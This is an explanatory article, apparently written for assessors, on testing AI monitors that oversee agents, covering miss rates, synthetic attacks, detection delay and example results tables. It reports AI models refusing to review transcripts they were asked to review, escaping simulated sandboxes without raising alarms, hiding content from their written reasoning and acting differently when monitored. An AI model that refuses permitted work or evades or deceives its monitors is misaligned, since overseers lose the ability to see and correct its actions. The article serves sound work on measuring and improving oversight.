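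More test cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because even ten thousand attacks generated in one way would give a precise miss rate only for that kind of attack. The miss rate for another kind could be a hundred times higher. It is more useful to generate attacks in several ways and report the results separately. An operator deciding how far to trust the monitor should give most weight to the worst result, unless there is good reason to think those attacks are unrealistic.

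A clear advantage of synthetic attacks is that the tester knows the right answer. Apollo Research argues that developers need an almost unlimited supply of reliably labeled transcripts to train and select monitors, preferably from sources they can refresh as agents change. Developers can get such transcripts by giving agents hidden side tasks, as in the ones Aether used, so that the tester doesn't have to guess an agent's motives.

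Apollo Research also points out that much of the work on monitors consists of raising a score, and that developers could soon hand this work to automated agents. Monitors would improve, but the score would become a less reliable measure of real performance, because a monitor can become good at the particular attacks in the test. An assessor should keep a separate set of attacks that the monitor's developers have never seen.

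### Agents that are becoming harder to monitor

Even an accurate test result can go out of date when the agents change. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models and finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

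One of these properties is how much of its thinking a model has to write down. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

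These results matter most for monitors that read an agent's reasoning. Access to that reasoning has usually made monitoring easier, but if less of it appears in the transcript, the monitor has to rely more on the agent's actions. An assessor should ask for hit rates with and without the reasoning, since the rate without it shows how well the monitor would do if the reasoning became uninformative.

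AISI also tested a monitor that saw only actions. Models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model tested, whose developer AISI doesn't name.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the figure for all runs is about 16%. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The measure depends on both how often the agent succeeds and how often the monitor misses a success. If earlier agents got out in 20% of attempts and Mythos 5.2 in 60%, a monitor that missed three-quarters of the successful attempts in both cases would produce figures of 15% and 45%. More harm would get past the monitor,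 even though it was no worse than before. An assessor needs the number of successful attempts, as well as the number of those that raised no alarm, to tell whether a higher figure reflects a more capable agent or a worse monitor.

The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. It also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, which is another reason not to rely entirely on tests that an agent could recognise.

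### What an assessor should ask for

In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Anyone who has to judge such a document, or a company's own monitoring report, could begin by asking for a table like this one, which uses invented results:

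| Length in tokens | Escalated, act near the start | Escalated, act in the middle | Escalated, act near the end | Harmless transcripts sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50,000 | 51 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 |
| 50,000 to 300,000 | 46 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 47 of 100 | 14 of 1,000 |
| Over 300,000 | 39 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 31 of 1,000 |

As in the earlier padding tests, every row uses the same harmful acts. The system clearly does worse on acts in the middle of the longest transcripts, where the true hit rate is plausibly 12% to 27%, compared with 40% to 60% for the shortest transcripts. The difference between 51 and 46 could easily be chance. More harmless transcripts also reach reviewers as length increases, so the drop in hits isn't simply due to the system flagging more cautiously.

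Filling in such a table takes 900 harmful test transcripts, and the reviewers' time would be the main expense. A company could run all 900 through the automated stages and give reviewers a random sample of those that get through at each length and position.

If a test includes too few harmless transcripts, an assessor may also be unable to tell from the measured rate alone whether the company has enough reviewers. If a system sends three of 300 harmless long transcripts to reviewers, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.9%. Over 100,000 such transcripts, that range means about 57 to 480 hours of reading, at ten minutes per flagged transcript.

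The delay to detection should be measured from the harmful act, not from the end of the session or the moment a monitor raised the flag. If an agent does something harmful two hours into a 20-hour session and the monitor starts only when the session ends, 18 hours pass before the review begins. Long sessions can therefore delay detection as well as lead to more misses.

Average detection delay can also mislead, because it leaves out the cases the system never caught. Suppose a system catches 30 of 100 harmful acts within a day, another 15 within a week, and never catches the other 55. The average delay for the 45 it caught might look respectable. A better measure is the share of all test cases that the system caught within an hour, a day and a week.

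Finally, the assessor should ask when the company last ran the tests and what it has changed since. Changing the agent, monitor, prompt, threshold or filter can alter the results. When Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with METR's original prompt, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts, although the older Opus 4.8 had done the job well. A company that switched to either newer model without testing it could have lost a whole stage of its monitoring system.

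To compare an old monitor with a new one, the company can run both on the same transcripts and look at the cases where they disagree. If the new monitor catches 30 cases that the old one missed and misses 10 that the old one caught, it is very probably better on those transcripts, even if both catch hundreds of others. When the agent changes, the company also needs new transcripts, because the old ones contain only the previous agent's mistakes and misconduct.
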